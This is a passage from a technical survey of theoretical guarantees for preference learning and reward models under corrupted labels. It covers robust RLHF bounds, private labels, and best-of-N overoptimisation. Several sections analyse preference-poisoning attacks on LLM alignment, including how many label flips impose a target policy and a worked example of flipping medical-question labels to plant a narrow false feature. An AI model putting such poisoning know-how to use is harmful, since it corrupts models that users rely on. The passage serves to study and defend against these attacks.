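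Finally, the learner must know ε, which determines both how many comparisons to drop and how wide to make the confidence set. Overestimating ε can inflate the fitted lead. Suppose all labels are uncorrupted, and in every comparison people prefer the better answer 99% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 4.6 points. If the developer sets ε to 1%, trimming removes every case in which the worse answer won. The better answer then wins every remaining comparison, and the fitted lead grows to the maximum the method allows.

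### The bounds at the size of a reward model

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the suboptimality gap, each under a different coverage condition:

- Uniform coverage requires the feature differences to vary by at least ξ in every direction, with a similar condition on the sums of the two trajectories' features.
- The second condition limits the relative condition number κ, which compares how much the comparison policy uses each direction with how well the data cover it.
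- The third limits the generalised coverage ratio ν, which is more sensitive to weak coverage. Halving the coverage of the direction that the policy uses doubles κ but quadruples ν.

The table gives the bounds for a single decision (H = 1) with 4,096 features, where κ, ν and all constants equal 1. It uses ξ = 2/d, the largest value possible when feature vectors have length at most one.

| Coverage condition | Bound | Value at ε = 1% | ε needed for a gap of 0.1 |
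|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (1 + √d)ε/ξ | theorem doesn't apply | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Relative condition number | d√(κε) + d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4) | 570 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Generalised coverage ratio | d^(3/2)ν√ε | 26,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

If rewards are of order 1, a policy can lose at most an amount of order 1, so the values of 570 and 26,000 are vacuous. The third bound falls to 0.1 only if no more than one comparison in about seven trillion is corrupt. The first theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so it applies only when ε is below 0.01%, or about ten corrupt comparisons in 100,000. Even at that limit, the bound is 13.

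These figures are optimistic because κ and ν can be large. If the data are spread evenly over all directions and the comparison policy concentrates on one, κ is around d/2 and ν is around d²/4, or about four million.

In another respect they are much too pessimistic. Most of the 26,000 comes from one loose step in the proof, which bounds the mean square of the features in any single direction by d. The feature vectors have length at most one, so the mean square can't exceed 1. Correcting this makes the bound for a single decision 4,096 times smaller. It falls to order ν√(dε), which is 6.4 at ε = 1%. That is still vacuous, but a gap of 0.1 now requires ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹³.

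### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A vacuous upper bound holds for every method, including one that ignores the data, so it is not evidence for or against any of them. Showing that a method fails requires either an example where it does badly or a lower bound that applies to all methods.

Linear problems have such a lower bound. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) argue in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that the attack on the rarest state–action pair carries over to preferences, since comparisons are no more informative than numerical rewards and the attack changes only rewards. The unavoidable loss is then of order dε. With 4,096 features that behave like separate table entries, corrupting about 0.024% of the data can completely hide the value of one of them, so no method can guarantee a good policy for every problem of this kind at ε = 1%.

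Under uniform coverage, the theory therefore guarantees a gap of 0.1 when ε is below about 10⁻⁶ and rules out a useful guarantee when ε is above about 2 × 10⁻⁴. It does neither for values in between. The lower bound applies to the worst data that meet the assumptions, so the same method could do much better on a reward model whose features overlap heavily.

Part of the difficulty also doesn't arise for language models, because some of the dimension factors come from planning with corrupted records of transitions. With a large, clean set of prompts, a developer could work out the best policy for any candidate reward almost exactly. If the planning error in Mandal and colleagues' general theorem is close to zero, the remaining corruption term is of order d^(1/4)√(κε), or 0.8 at the values above. But the theorem multiplies this term by a constant of at least 4, which depends on how strong people's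 preferences can be.

### Why strong preferences weaken the guarantee

The source of this constant is clearest in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, which considers a single decision and lets the attacker change only labels. Suppose every feature difference x has length at most 1 and the reward weights have length at most B, so no margin exceeds B.

Flipping one label changes that comparison's gradient by x, which has length at most 1. Flipping an ε share of the labels therefore changes the average gradient by at most ε. The fitted weights have to move until the gradient is back in balance, and how far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. In any direction, the curvature is at least ξ times the slope of the logistic curve, and the slope is smallest at the largest margin. The error in the weights is thus at most of order

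(ε/ξ) × (2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

The second factor, the link constant, is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at margin B. It is 4 at B = 0, 22 at B = 3, 150 at B = 5 and 22,000 at B = 10. It grows so quickly because, when nearly everyone agrees, a few flipped labels can hide a large difference in reward.

This argument uses ordinary maximum likelihood, without trimming or filtering. If only labels can be corrupted and the weights are bounded, maximum likelihood has a guarantee of order ε, slightly better than the order ε log(1/ε) that earlier work proved for trimmed likelihood. The same reasoning mostly holds if the attacker can also change the features, as long as the features' length stays bounded and ε is well below ξ. Trimming and filtering matter most when corrupted features can be very large.

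The simpler method's bound still depends on the dimension. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d in this setting, the bound under uniform coverage is at best dε times the link constant, or about 210 at ε = 1% and B = 1. This matches the lower bound apart from the link constant. Under partial coverage, the bound is of order √(dκε) times the link constant, or about 33 with κ = 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no step that penalises uncertainty, requires data that cover every policy in the class, not just the comparison policy.

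The link constant is probably too pessimistic for real data, because it is computed as if every comparison had the largest possible margin. If most pairs are closely matched, the average curvature is much higher than the proof assumes. But Zhou and colleagues report that nearly all theorems on learning from preferences contain the constant, with or without corruption. They also found that an earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' proof left it out by mistake.

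The 2026 revision replaces it with an exponential factor, but the proof assumes that no margin exceeds L, the maximum length of a trajectory's feature vector. The paper's assumptions allow weights of length √d, so with 4,096 features and L = 1, margins could reach 64. The link constant would then be more than 10²⁷.

### Corruption of private labels

Preferences can reveal personal information, so developers may want to hide individual answers. In randomised response, a standard method, the annotator's software flips each label with a known probability η before anyone else sees it. No single recorded label then proves what a person chose, but a learning algorithm can use η to correct for the flips on average, by subtracting η from an option's recorded share of votes and dividing the result by 1 − 2η.

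Randomised response flips each preference label with probability η. Suppose many people judge the same pair of answers, 60% prefer answer A, and η is 25%. Randomised response turns the 60% into 55%, and correcting for the flips turns it back into 60%. Zhou and colleagues prove bounds for attacks before and after randomised response, and find that corruption does more damage when it comes after.

- If an attacker first changes 1% of the labels, the share falls to 59%. Randomised response turns this into 54.5%, and the correction restores 59%. The final error is one percentage point.
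- If the attacker changes 1% of the labels after randomised response, the recorded share falls from 55% to 54%. The correction turns this into 58%, an error of two points.

In the first case, randomised response weakens the attack, and the correction restores it to its original strength. In the second, nothing weakens the attack, but the correction still amplifies it by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). This factor grows with stronger privacy and is 5 at η = 40%.

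In Zhou and colleagues' bounds, the corruption term for late attacks is larger by exactly this factor. They believe the factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage, but suspect that its square root might be enough under partial coverage. Late corruption also gave worse results in a small test with GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and 1,697 synthetic comparisons, though it left more labels flipped overall.

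Randomly flipping preference labels with a known probability is mathematically the same as randomised response, so the analysis covers this case too. For DPO with log-linear policies, Zhou and colleagues show that the error under such flips shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The previous analysis had proved only 1/n^(1/4). Halving the error bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons instead of sixteen.

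### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents, each with its own reward and its own preference labels. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures failure by adding up how much each agent could gain from such a change.

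The data must now cover the equilibrium policies and every deviation by a single agent, since the learner can't otherwise determine whether an agent would gain by deviating. Under this condition, the corruption term for one decision is of order md^(3/4)√ε, where m is the number of agents. For two agents, 4,096 features, ε = 1% and coverage constants of 1, this is about 100.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even with clean data, so the paper also gives an algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents follow a shared random plan and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The corruption term is the same, and the running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

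The paper gives two reasons for keeping the rewards linear. Existing robust theory for general function classes relies on Ye and colleagues' cumulative measure of corruption, which isn't well defined when the data contain only preferences. Also, according to the paper, no robust maximum-likelihood method is known to work beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

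### Avoiding the worst outcomes online

Average reward can be high even when a few episodes go very badly. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) therefore maximise the average reward over the worst share q of episodes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. At q = 5%, only the worst 5% of episodes count, and at q = 100% the measure is the ordinary average.

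The learner is online. In each of K episodes, it tries a policy, and a person compares the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each honest label and may flip it, up to a total of C labels. The learner must know the features and an upper limit on C.

A false label does the most damage when its features point in a direction that the learner has rarely seen, because few other comparisons contradict it. Ni and Lai give such comparisons less weight, and fix the weight before the label arrives so that the adversary can't influence it. With known transitions, the regret is of order

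(d/s)√(K/q) + dC/(sq),

where s is the smallest slope of the curve that turns margins into choice probabilities. For the logistic curve, s is at most 1/4, so the penalty for C flips is at least 4dC/q. The division by q arises because each episode in the worst 5% counts twenty times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and so do errors in its reward.

With 4,096 features, s = 1/4 and q = 100%, the corruption term per episode is below 1 only if fewer than about 60 labels in a million are flipped. At q = 5%, the limit is about 3 in a million. The first term also stays above 1 per episode until K reaches about 270 million, and each episode needs a human comparison. With ten features, 1,600 episodes would be enough to bring that term below 1. A guarantee like this could therefore be useful for a small control task, but not for a language model's reward head.

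### How many false preferences an attack needs

Other theorems concern how many false preferences an attacker needs to impose a particular policy or reward on a learner that uses ordinary training. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who add invented comparisons to an existing dataset, for both RLHF and DPO. According to the summary of this result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Collecting more honest data therefore raises the number of false comparisons an attacker needs, but not their share of the dataset.

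Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips needed by an attacker who can only flip existing labels. They consider DPO with policies that are log-linear in fixed features. At the attacker's target policy, the original data produce a total gradient of length G that pulls training away from the target, and the flips have to cancel it. Each flip changes the total gradient by at most 2β, where β is the penalty coefficient in DPO, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

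Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and the average gradient per comparison at the target has length 0.1β. Then G is 10,000β, and the attacker must flip at least 5,000 labels, or 5% of the data. With a million similar comparisons, the attacker must flip at least 50,000. The number needed may be higher than this minimum, and the attacker can't reach some targets by flipping any number of labels.

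These results are less reassuring for narrow attacks, such as reversing the preferences on a single topic. A target that differs from the honest policy on only a few prompts has a small gradient, so the lower bound is small too.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) derives lower and upper bounds on how much an attacker must change the labels to impose a chosen reward. Its main theorems assume fixed features and idealise the attack by letting the attacker change the probability of each label instead of flipping whole labels. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different patterns of labels lead to exactly the same fitted reward. The pattern closest to the original labels can require far fewer changes than relabelling every comparison to match the attacker's target, so counting the labels that disagree with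 that target can greatly overstate the changes an attack needs.

This is consistent with the defensive bounds, which improve as the number of features falls, because the two kinds of theorem measure different things. A model with few features can represent fewer rewards, so an attacker has fewer ways to mislead it, and the defensive bounds cover the worst of them. Kusaka and colleagues fix one reward that the model can represent and look for the fewest label flips that impose it. Their bounds, like those of Yang and colleagues, apply to learners that give every label equal weight, and do not give the number of flips needed to defeat trimmed likelihood or a cautious policy.

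## Do results for general function classes cover neural networks?

The guarantees for preference learning assume a reward that is linear in known features. A neural network's score isn't linear in its parameters, so a guarantee for networks has to hold for a much wider class of functions. Ye and colleagues prove such a guarantee for offline reinforcement learning with recorded rewards. The learner picks from a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, and the class can be almost anything that contains the functions the learner needs. The set of functions that a given network can compute across all settings of its weights could be such a class.

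So the theorem doesn't exclude neural networks. But its bound depends on how flexible the function class is and how well the data determine a function within it, and for networks these quantities can make the bound vacuous.

### Why least squares fails

For a single decision, the problem is regression. Record i has an input zᵢ and a label, which is the true value f(zᵢ) plus noise plus a corruption ζᵢ. The total size of the corruptions is ζ. Let g be the function in the class that fits the labels best by least squares. Its squared error on the recorded labels is no larger than that of the true function, and rearranging this fact gives

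Σ(g(zᵢ) − f(zᵢ))² ≤ noise term + 2Σ(g(zᵢ) − f(zᵢ))ζᵢ.

The noise term is of order ln N, where the covering number N is how many functions are needed to closely approximate every function in the class. The last term can be as large as 2ζ, because two functions with values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. With a million records and ζ = 10,000, the corruption could add 20,000 to the total squared error. Spread evenly, that would be an error of 0.14 per record. But the bound also allows an error of 1 on 20,000 records and no error elsewhere, which could ruin a policy that depends on those records.

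The corruption term is large only if the fit is wrong at the corrupted records, and this is easiest where few other records constrain the fit. Ye and colleagues therefore divide each record's squared error by a weight σᵢ², which is larger where the rest of the data constrain the prediction less. They measure the uncertainty at record i by the largest value of

|f₁(zᵢ) − f₂(zᵢ)| / √(λ + Σⱼ(f₁(zⱼ) − f₂(zⱼ))²/σⱼ²)

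over all pairs of functions f₁ and f₂ in the class, where λ is a positive constant. The ratio is large if two functions can disagree at zᵢ while nearly agreeing on the dataset as a whole. For a linear class, it is roughly one over the square root of the number of records that point in the same direction as zᵢ. The weight σᵢ² is the uncertainty divided by a constant α, or 1 if that is larger.

The weights appear in their own definition, so the algorithm starts them all at 1 and recomputes them until none more than doubles in a round. With these weights, the square root of the total weighted error is at most of order αζ + √ln N. Setting α to (√ln N)/ζ makes the corruption term, αζ, no larger than the noise term, √ln N.

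In a problem with a few separate actions, all records of one action have the same weight, so the weights don't change the action's estimated reward, which is still a plain average. They change the penalty that the pessimistic learner subtracts to account for corruption. For an action with a small number m of records, this penalty is of order ζ/m, the same as the older penalty for tabular problems. In richer function classes, the weights also change the fit, because each record affects predictions at other inputs.

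### The bound and its size for networks

For a single decision, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

√(ln N/(Cn)) + ζ/(Cn),

where C measures coverage. For any two functions in the class, the average squared difference over the data must be at least C times the largest squared difference anywhere. If C is close to 1, functions that agree on the data also agree everywhere else.

In a linear class with feature vectors of length at most one, C is at most of order 1/d, so the corruption term is ζd/n, or dε. By the same reasoning, plain least squares would give √(dε). When d = 100 and ε = 0.01%, dε is 0.01 and √(dε) is 0.1. Ye and colleagues also adapt the attack on the rarest state–action pair to show that no method can improve on ζd/n for linear problems.

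The learner has to know ζ to choose α. But if ζ is at most about √n, the learner can set α to 1/√n without knowing ζ, and the error stays of the same order as on clean data. For 160,000 records, this covers a total corruption of about 400, or 0.25% of the number of records.

A standard estimate of ln N for a network is its number of parameters times a logarithm. With 8 billion parameters and a million comparisons, ln N/n would be at least 8,000, so the first term would be vacuous even with clean data and perfect coverage. This estimate may be far too high for a trained network, because limits on the size of the weights can make ln N much smaller.

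Coverage is a harder problem. If a network can raise its output at one input without changing it at any input in the data, then two functions in the class agree on all the data but disagree at that input, so C is zero. Ye and colleagues also give a version of the bound that requires coverage only where the comparison policy goes. That version still depends on the largest difference between functions consistent with the data, so it also fails if the policy visits an input that the data miss.

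### The version that ran on networks

The theorem doesn't cover the method Ye and colleagues tested. Its uncertainty depends on the largest disagreement between any two networks, and nobody can search over all pairs to find it. They instead trained ten networks and used the spread of their predictions. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the spread of repeated estimates matches the theorem's uncertainty, but no such result exists for deep networks. They also computed the weights in a single pass instead of repeating the calculation until it settled, and tuned α by trial.

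The 2023 experiments used three simulated robots and four kinds of corruption. The method scored 2,213 on average with the weights and 1,084 without them, a gain of 104%. The weighted version scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but the average gain was 29% on one robot and 195% on another. Results also varied a lot between runs, and in one setting the standard deviation (1,660) was larger than the mean score (1,425). The experiments trained small control networks on numerical rewards, so they are weak evidence about language-model reward models.

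### The eluder dimension of one ReLU unit

Many guarantees for online learning measure the flexibility of a function class by its eluder dimension. Suppose a learner observes the true function at one input after another. A new input counts as a surprise if some function in the class nearly matches the true function at all earlier inputs (the squared differences add up to at most ε′²) but differs from it by more than ε′ at the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible run of surprises. The accuracy ε′ is unrelated to the corruption fraction ε.

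For linear functions of d inputs with weights of length at most R, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(R/ε′). Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, show that it is far larger for a single ReLU unit, the basic component of many neural networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its eluder dimension is at least

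(R/4ε′)^(d/2).

The proof takes R = 2 and uses as many points as possible on the unit sphere such that the inner product of any two is at most 1 − ε′. For each point u, the unit max(0, u·x − (1 − ε′)) outputs ε′ at u and zero at every other point in the set.

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. No matter how many points the learner has checked, the next point's unit fits all the observations perfectly but is off by ε′ at that next point, so every point is a surprise. The condition on inner products means the points are at least √(2ε′) apart, and the sphere can hold at least (1/2ε′)^(d/2) such points.

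For a ReLU unit with d = 20 inputs and ε′ = 0.05, R/4ε′ is 10 and the eluder dimension is at least 10¹⁰. For linear functions with the same d, R and ε′, it is of order 70. With 4,096 inputs, the lower bound for the ReLU unit would be 10^2,048.

### What a large eluder dimension leaves open

A regret bound with a factor of 10¹⁰ is useless, but it doesn't show that any method performs badly. In the construction above, a learner that never finds the one active unit loses only 0.05 per decision. The construction involves no corruption, so it can't show that networks are especially fragile when labels are wrong. It also allows any function that fits the data, whereas training selects a particular one.

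The eluder dimension can be misleading even for simple models. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pass a linear score through a curve, such as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. It proves that the eluder dimension of the logistic version grows exponentially with S, the largest allowed length of the weights. The constants in the proof are tiny, so the lower bound exceeds d only when S is above about 50,000. Counting only functions close to the true one reduces the dimension to order d times a logarithm. The exponential factor then moves to a part of the regret bound that barely grows with the number of rounds.

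*A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different measure, the dissimilarity dimension, which is bounded above by the eluder dimension. The paper gives problems where the eluder analysis yields arbitrarily large bounds but the dissimilarity analysis guarantees low regret. So even when a large eluder dimension prevents one kind of proof, other kinds may still work.

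The narrow units in Li and colleagues' proof are hard to find whatever measure is used, though, because a learner sees a nonzero value only if it tests an input close to u. With data spread evenly over the sphere in 20 dimensions, even the wider region where u·x exceeds 0.9 contains only about one input in 70 million.

### Corrupting one small ball

The next argument does give a lower bound for every method, if we know only that the true function is smooth. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (such functions are called Lipschitz).

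An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the data can replace every label in a ball of radius r = ε^(1/d), because the ball contains a fraction r^d of the data, up to constants. The adversary chooses new labels that fit a function with a cone-shaped bump of height r inside the ball. The corrupted data then look exactly like clean data from a function that has the bump. Any method must therefore be wrong by at least r/2 at the centre of the ball, either with the clean data or with the corrupted data.

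The largest error is thus of order ε^(1/d), which approaches 1 as the dimension d grows. But the bump adds only about r² × r^d = ε^(1+2/d) to the average squared error, which is always less than ε.

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, find slightly larger errors. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable maximum error is of order ε^(1/(d+1)) and the best achievable average squared error is of order ε^((d+2)/(d+1)), plus sampling terms that shrink with more data. The errors are larger because the honest labels are noisy. To make a 50% preference look like a 60% preference, an adversary needs to flip only 10% of the labels in the ball, rather than all of them. Faking a bump of height r requires flipping a share of about r of those labels. The adversary can therefore target a larger ball, with r × r^d = ε, which gives both rates.

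The table shows the errors for ε = 1%, without constants or sampling error.

| Dimension | Largest error, noiseless labels | Largest error, noisy labels | Average squared error, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Zhao and Wan's first method estimates the function at each input from nearby labels, using Huber's loss. It fails where more than half of those labels are bad. They repair it by replacing the estimate with the closest Lipschitz function, which removes narrow spikes. The repair improves the average squared error from order ε to the rate above, but in 20 dimensions at ε = 1%, that only reduces it from 0.010 to 0.008. The repair can't improve the order of the largest error, because that order is already the best possible. It also takes a lot of computation. Zhao and Wan use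 a grid with 20 points per axis in two dimensions, and an equally fine grid in 20 dimensions would need about 10²⁶ points.

More smoothness helps if the function has few inputs. If it has s bounded derivatives, a bump of width r can be only about r^s high, and the same reasoning gives a largest error of order ε^(s/(d+s)). Reducing that to 0.1 at ε = 1% requires as many bounded derivatives as inputs (s = d).

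Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, study functions of a single input with a limit on their average squared curvature. They show that the smoothing spline (ordinary least squares with a penalty on curvature) still converges to the true function as data accumulate if the labels are bounded and the corrupted share shrinks to zero. If the share stays constant, no method can guarantee convergence, even with one input.

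Smoothness alone is also too weak an assumption for learning from clean data. With 160,000 clean records and 20 input variables, Zhao and Wan's rate for the largest error is 0.58, ignoring constants. If reward models predict well at new inputs, the true reward must have more structure than smoothness, and that structure might also limit what an adversary can do.

### Frozen features and a linear head

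One such structure is a reward that is linear in features a language model learned before it saw any preference data. A developer can freeze these features and train only the final linear layer. Comparisons on different topics then share the same weights, so honest labels on one topic can counteract false labels on another. The linear guarantees apply, with d = 4,096 instead of the full model's billions of parameters.

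As in the linear case, the worst-case error bound of order dε is vacuous at ε = 1%. A frozen model has a second source of error, because the true reward is never exactly linear in the features. Let δ be the largest gap, over all possible answers, between the true reward and its best linear approximation.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) show in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that a gap of δ can turn into an error of order δ√d. Their learner chooses which actions to test and observes the rewards. By a classical theorem on the design of experiments, there is always a small set of test actions (at most about 35,000 for d = 4,096) from which least squares can predict the reward of every other action. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the test results, and the absolute weights add up to at most √(2d). A gap of δ in every test can therefore produce an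 error of up to δ√(2d), plus the gap δ for the predicted action itself.

For d = 4,096 features, √(2d) is about 91, so the action with the highest predicted reward can be worse than the best action by up to 2δ(1 + √(2d)), or about 183δ. Even if δ is 0.01, this guarantee allows a loss of 1.8 points.

Doing much better can require hundreds of millions of tests. In 4,096 dimensions, we can choose about 780 million unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all between -0.2 and 0.2. Let each vector be the features of one action, and suppose that one action earns 1 and the rest earn nothing. The linear function whose weights equal the good action's features predicts 1 for that action and between -0.2 and 0.2 for the others, so δ is at most 0.2. But testing an action that earns nothing rules out only that action, so the learner must test about half of the actions on average to find the good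 one.

The factor of √d disappears if only the average error matters. Lattimore and colleagues point out that, under reasonable conditions, the mean squared error is of order d/n + δ² when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A reward model with frozen features could therefore predict held-out comparisons well and still be badly wrong about a few answers.

Deliberate corruption is worse than misfit because an adversary can concentrate the errors. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) compares the two for a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with d known features. If the reward errors come from a small misfit in every round and add up to C over the run, the extra regret is of order √d·C. If an adversary chooses errors with the same total, it can force any deterministic algorithm to incur regret of order dC. With 4,096 features, √d is 64 and d is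 4,096.

### Low effective dimension

As in mean estimation, the number of features may overstate the difficulty. The effective dimension is the counterpart of the effective rank here. It is the sum of v/(v + τ) over all directions, where v is the variance in a direction and τ is a threshold. A direction with variance far above τ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with variance far below τ adds almost 0.

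In the earlier example of 4,096 features whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective dimension is about 60 for τ = 0.1 and 370 for τ = 0.01. If the variances instead fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it is only about 15 for τ = 0.01.

In Ye and colleagues' analysis of linear classes, the effective dimension replaces d if the comparison policy visits the same inputs as the data and the uncertainty weights don't change the coverage much. At ε = 1%, the corruption term would then be roughly 0.6 if the effective dimension is 60 and 0.15 if it is 15. The second value is small enough to be informative if the omitted constants are modest.

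Two further conditions must hold. The true reward must depend very little on the directions below the threshold, because the learner can't estimate the reward's weights there. The comparison policy must also not move far in those directions. Both conditions could fail on a specialised topic that makes up a small share of the prompts. The features that distinguish good answers on that topic have low variance over the whole dataset because they are rarely relevant, but they matter a great deal to a user who asks about it.

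Fast-falling variances can also reduce the amplification of misfit. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies kernel methods, which are linear methods with very many or infinitely many fixed features. With one input and suitable variances, the amplification grows logarithmically instead of as a square root. For certain kernels on m inputs, it grows as a logarithm raised to the power 2m − 1. That power is 39 for 20 inputs, so the improvement matters mainly when there are few inputs.

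### The kernel regime

Kernel results apply to some neural networks. If a network is extremely wide and training barely moves each weight, its output changes almost linearly with the weights. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features, which are the gradients of the output at the starting weights. There are as many features as parameters, but the effective dimension may be much smaller. Li and colleagues note that the eluder dimension of a kernel class is equivalent to its information gain, which stays small if the variances fall off quickly enough.

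For this to help, the true reward must be close to a function that the kernel can represent with weights of moderate size, and the variances must fall quickly. The second condition is hard to meet with many inputs. The quadratic functions of 4,096 inputs form a space of about 8.4 million dimensions, so a kernel that treats them all alike has an effective dimension in the millions. A kernel that strongly favours a few directions would avoid this, but those must be the directions the reward depends on.

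The kernel guarantee also applies only if the features change little during training. A developer could measure this change, but developers usually fine-tune a whole reward model because they want it to learn better features for judging answers.

### When corrupted labels shape the features

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and in each one, one answer is more accurate than the other by the same amount. People prefer the more accurate answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2 points. An attacker flips every label on medical questions, which make up 1% of the comparisons.

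If the reward model has a single fixed feature for accuracy, the 1,000 false comparisons lower the overall recorded preference for accuracy from 90% to 89.2% and the fitted margin from 2.2 to 2.1. The model still scores accurate medical answers higher than inaccurate ones because the 99,000 honest comparisons outweigh the false ones.

Now suppose training can create a second feature, which measures accuracy only on medical questions. The model can then fit a margin of 2.2 points on other questions and −2.2 points on medical ones. This lowers the loss on each medical comparison by about 1.7 on average, so training strongly favors creating the feature. The attacker supplies all the evidence about the new feature's weight. This is the same as the attack on the rarest state–action pair, except that here training has separated the medical comparisons from the rest.

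Frozen features protect against this only if they don't already contain something close to the medical accuracy feature. But forbidding such features would prevent the model from learning a different standard that people may sincerely apply to medical answers.

Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could learn the features from one half of the comparisons and fit the final layer on the other half. A linear theorem could then apply, because the features are fixed before the final layer is fit. But the theorem's assumptions would have to hold for features that the attacker helped to choose. The true reward may not be linear in those features, and the only comparisons that cover the medical feature may be corrupt in both halves.

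There is evidence that ordinary training can produce features this narrow. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on noisy labels by gradient descent with large steps, in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. Such training tends to settle where the loss has low curvature, and many researchers have thought these solutions predict well on new data. In high dimensions, Liang and colleagues found units that had large weights and were active on very few inputs, which they call neural shattering.

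Low curvature doesn't prevent it, because the curvature is an average over the whole dataset. A unit that is active on only a few records contributes little to the average, even if its weight is large. Liang and colleagues prove that, for some functions, the mean squared error of low-curvature solutions can't shrink faster than order n^(−2/(d+1)). With 20 inputs, halving this bound takes about 1,400 times as much data.

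Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, avoids this dependence on the dimension. A narrow unit needs large weights to have much effect on the output, so the penalty discourages narrow units. In one experiment, weight decay reduced the mean squared error from about 1.1 to 0.055.

These results concern random noise, and an adversary could do more damage. If a unit is active on only a few records, its weight depends on those few labels, so an attacker who controls them can set what the unit adds to the score. Weight decay penalizes such a unit but doesn't rule it out. In the medical example, learning the false feature lowers the total loss on the attacker's 1,000 labels by about 1,700. A penalty strong enough to outweigh that would also suppress any legitimate exception supported by a similar number of comparisons.

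## Does a small error in the reward model mean a good policy?

Most contamination theorems bound the error in the weights or the average error over the data. But training pushes a policy towards the answers that score highest, and the scores may be least accurate there. An adversary who corrupts one small ball of inputs hardly changes the average error, but can create a peak in the scores that training then pushes the policy towards.

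### From reward error to policy loss

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the learned policy earns at least as much *learned* reward as a comparison policy. It can then earn less *true* reward only if the reward model overrates its answers or underrates the comparison policy's. So its shortfall in true reward is at most the average reward error over its own answers plus the average error over the comparison policy's.

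Theorems usually bound the error over the data instead. Converting one into the other takes a factor for how much more often the policy gives an answer than the data did:

error under the policy ≤ (largest ratio of policy probability to data probability) × (average error over the data).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's average error is 0.01, and neither policy makes any answer more than three times as common as it was in the data. The loss is then at most 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. If the learned policy makes some answer a thousand times as common, the bound exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible loss. If it gives an answer that the data never contained, there is no bound.

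A version for squared errors is less strict:

error under the policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error over the data).

The coverage coefficient C is the average of the same ratio over the policy's own answers. It is 1 for a policy that matches the data and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were rare in the data.

### The best of 100

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, and the true rewards of those answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% have a true reward of 0, but because of corrupt labels the reward model gives them the top score of 1. Its average error is only 0.01, and it ranks two random answers correctly 98% of the time.

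The chance that 100 samples include at least one overrated answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and best-of-100 then returns an overrated answer.

| N | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The same reward model is very useful at N = 10 and worse than random choice at N = 100. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a fault confined to the top-scoring share δ of answers changes the average result by at most the reward range times 1 − (1−δ)^N, and this example reaches that limit. Developers who test with ten samples per prompt would hardly notice a fault in the top 1%.

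For best-of-100, C is about 50 and the mean squared error is 0.01, so the squared-error bound is 0.71, fairly close to the actual error of 0.63.

### What no selection rule can guarantee

A cleverer rule than best-of-N might avoid the problem, but only up to a point. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that can sample from the starting model, see how likely each answer was, and query the reward model. They prove that for every such method there is a problem in which it loses at least

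¼√(C × mean squared error)

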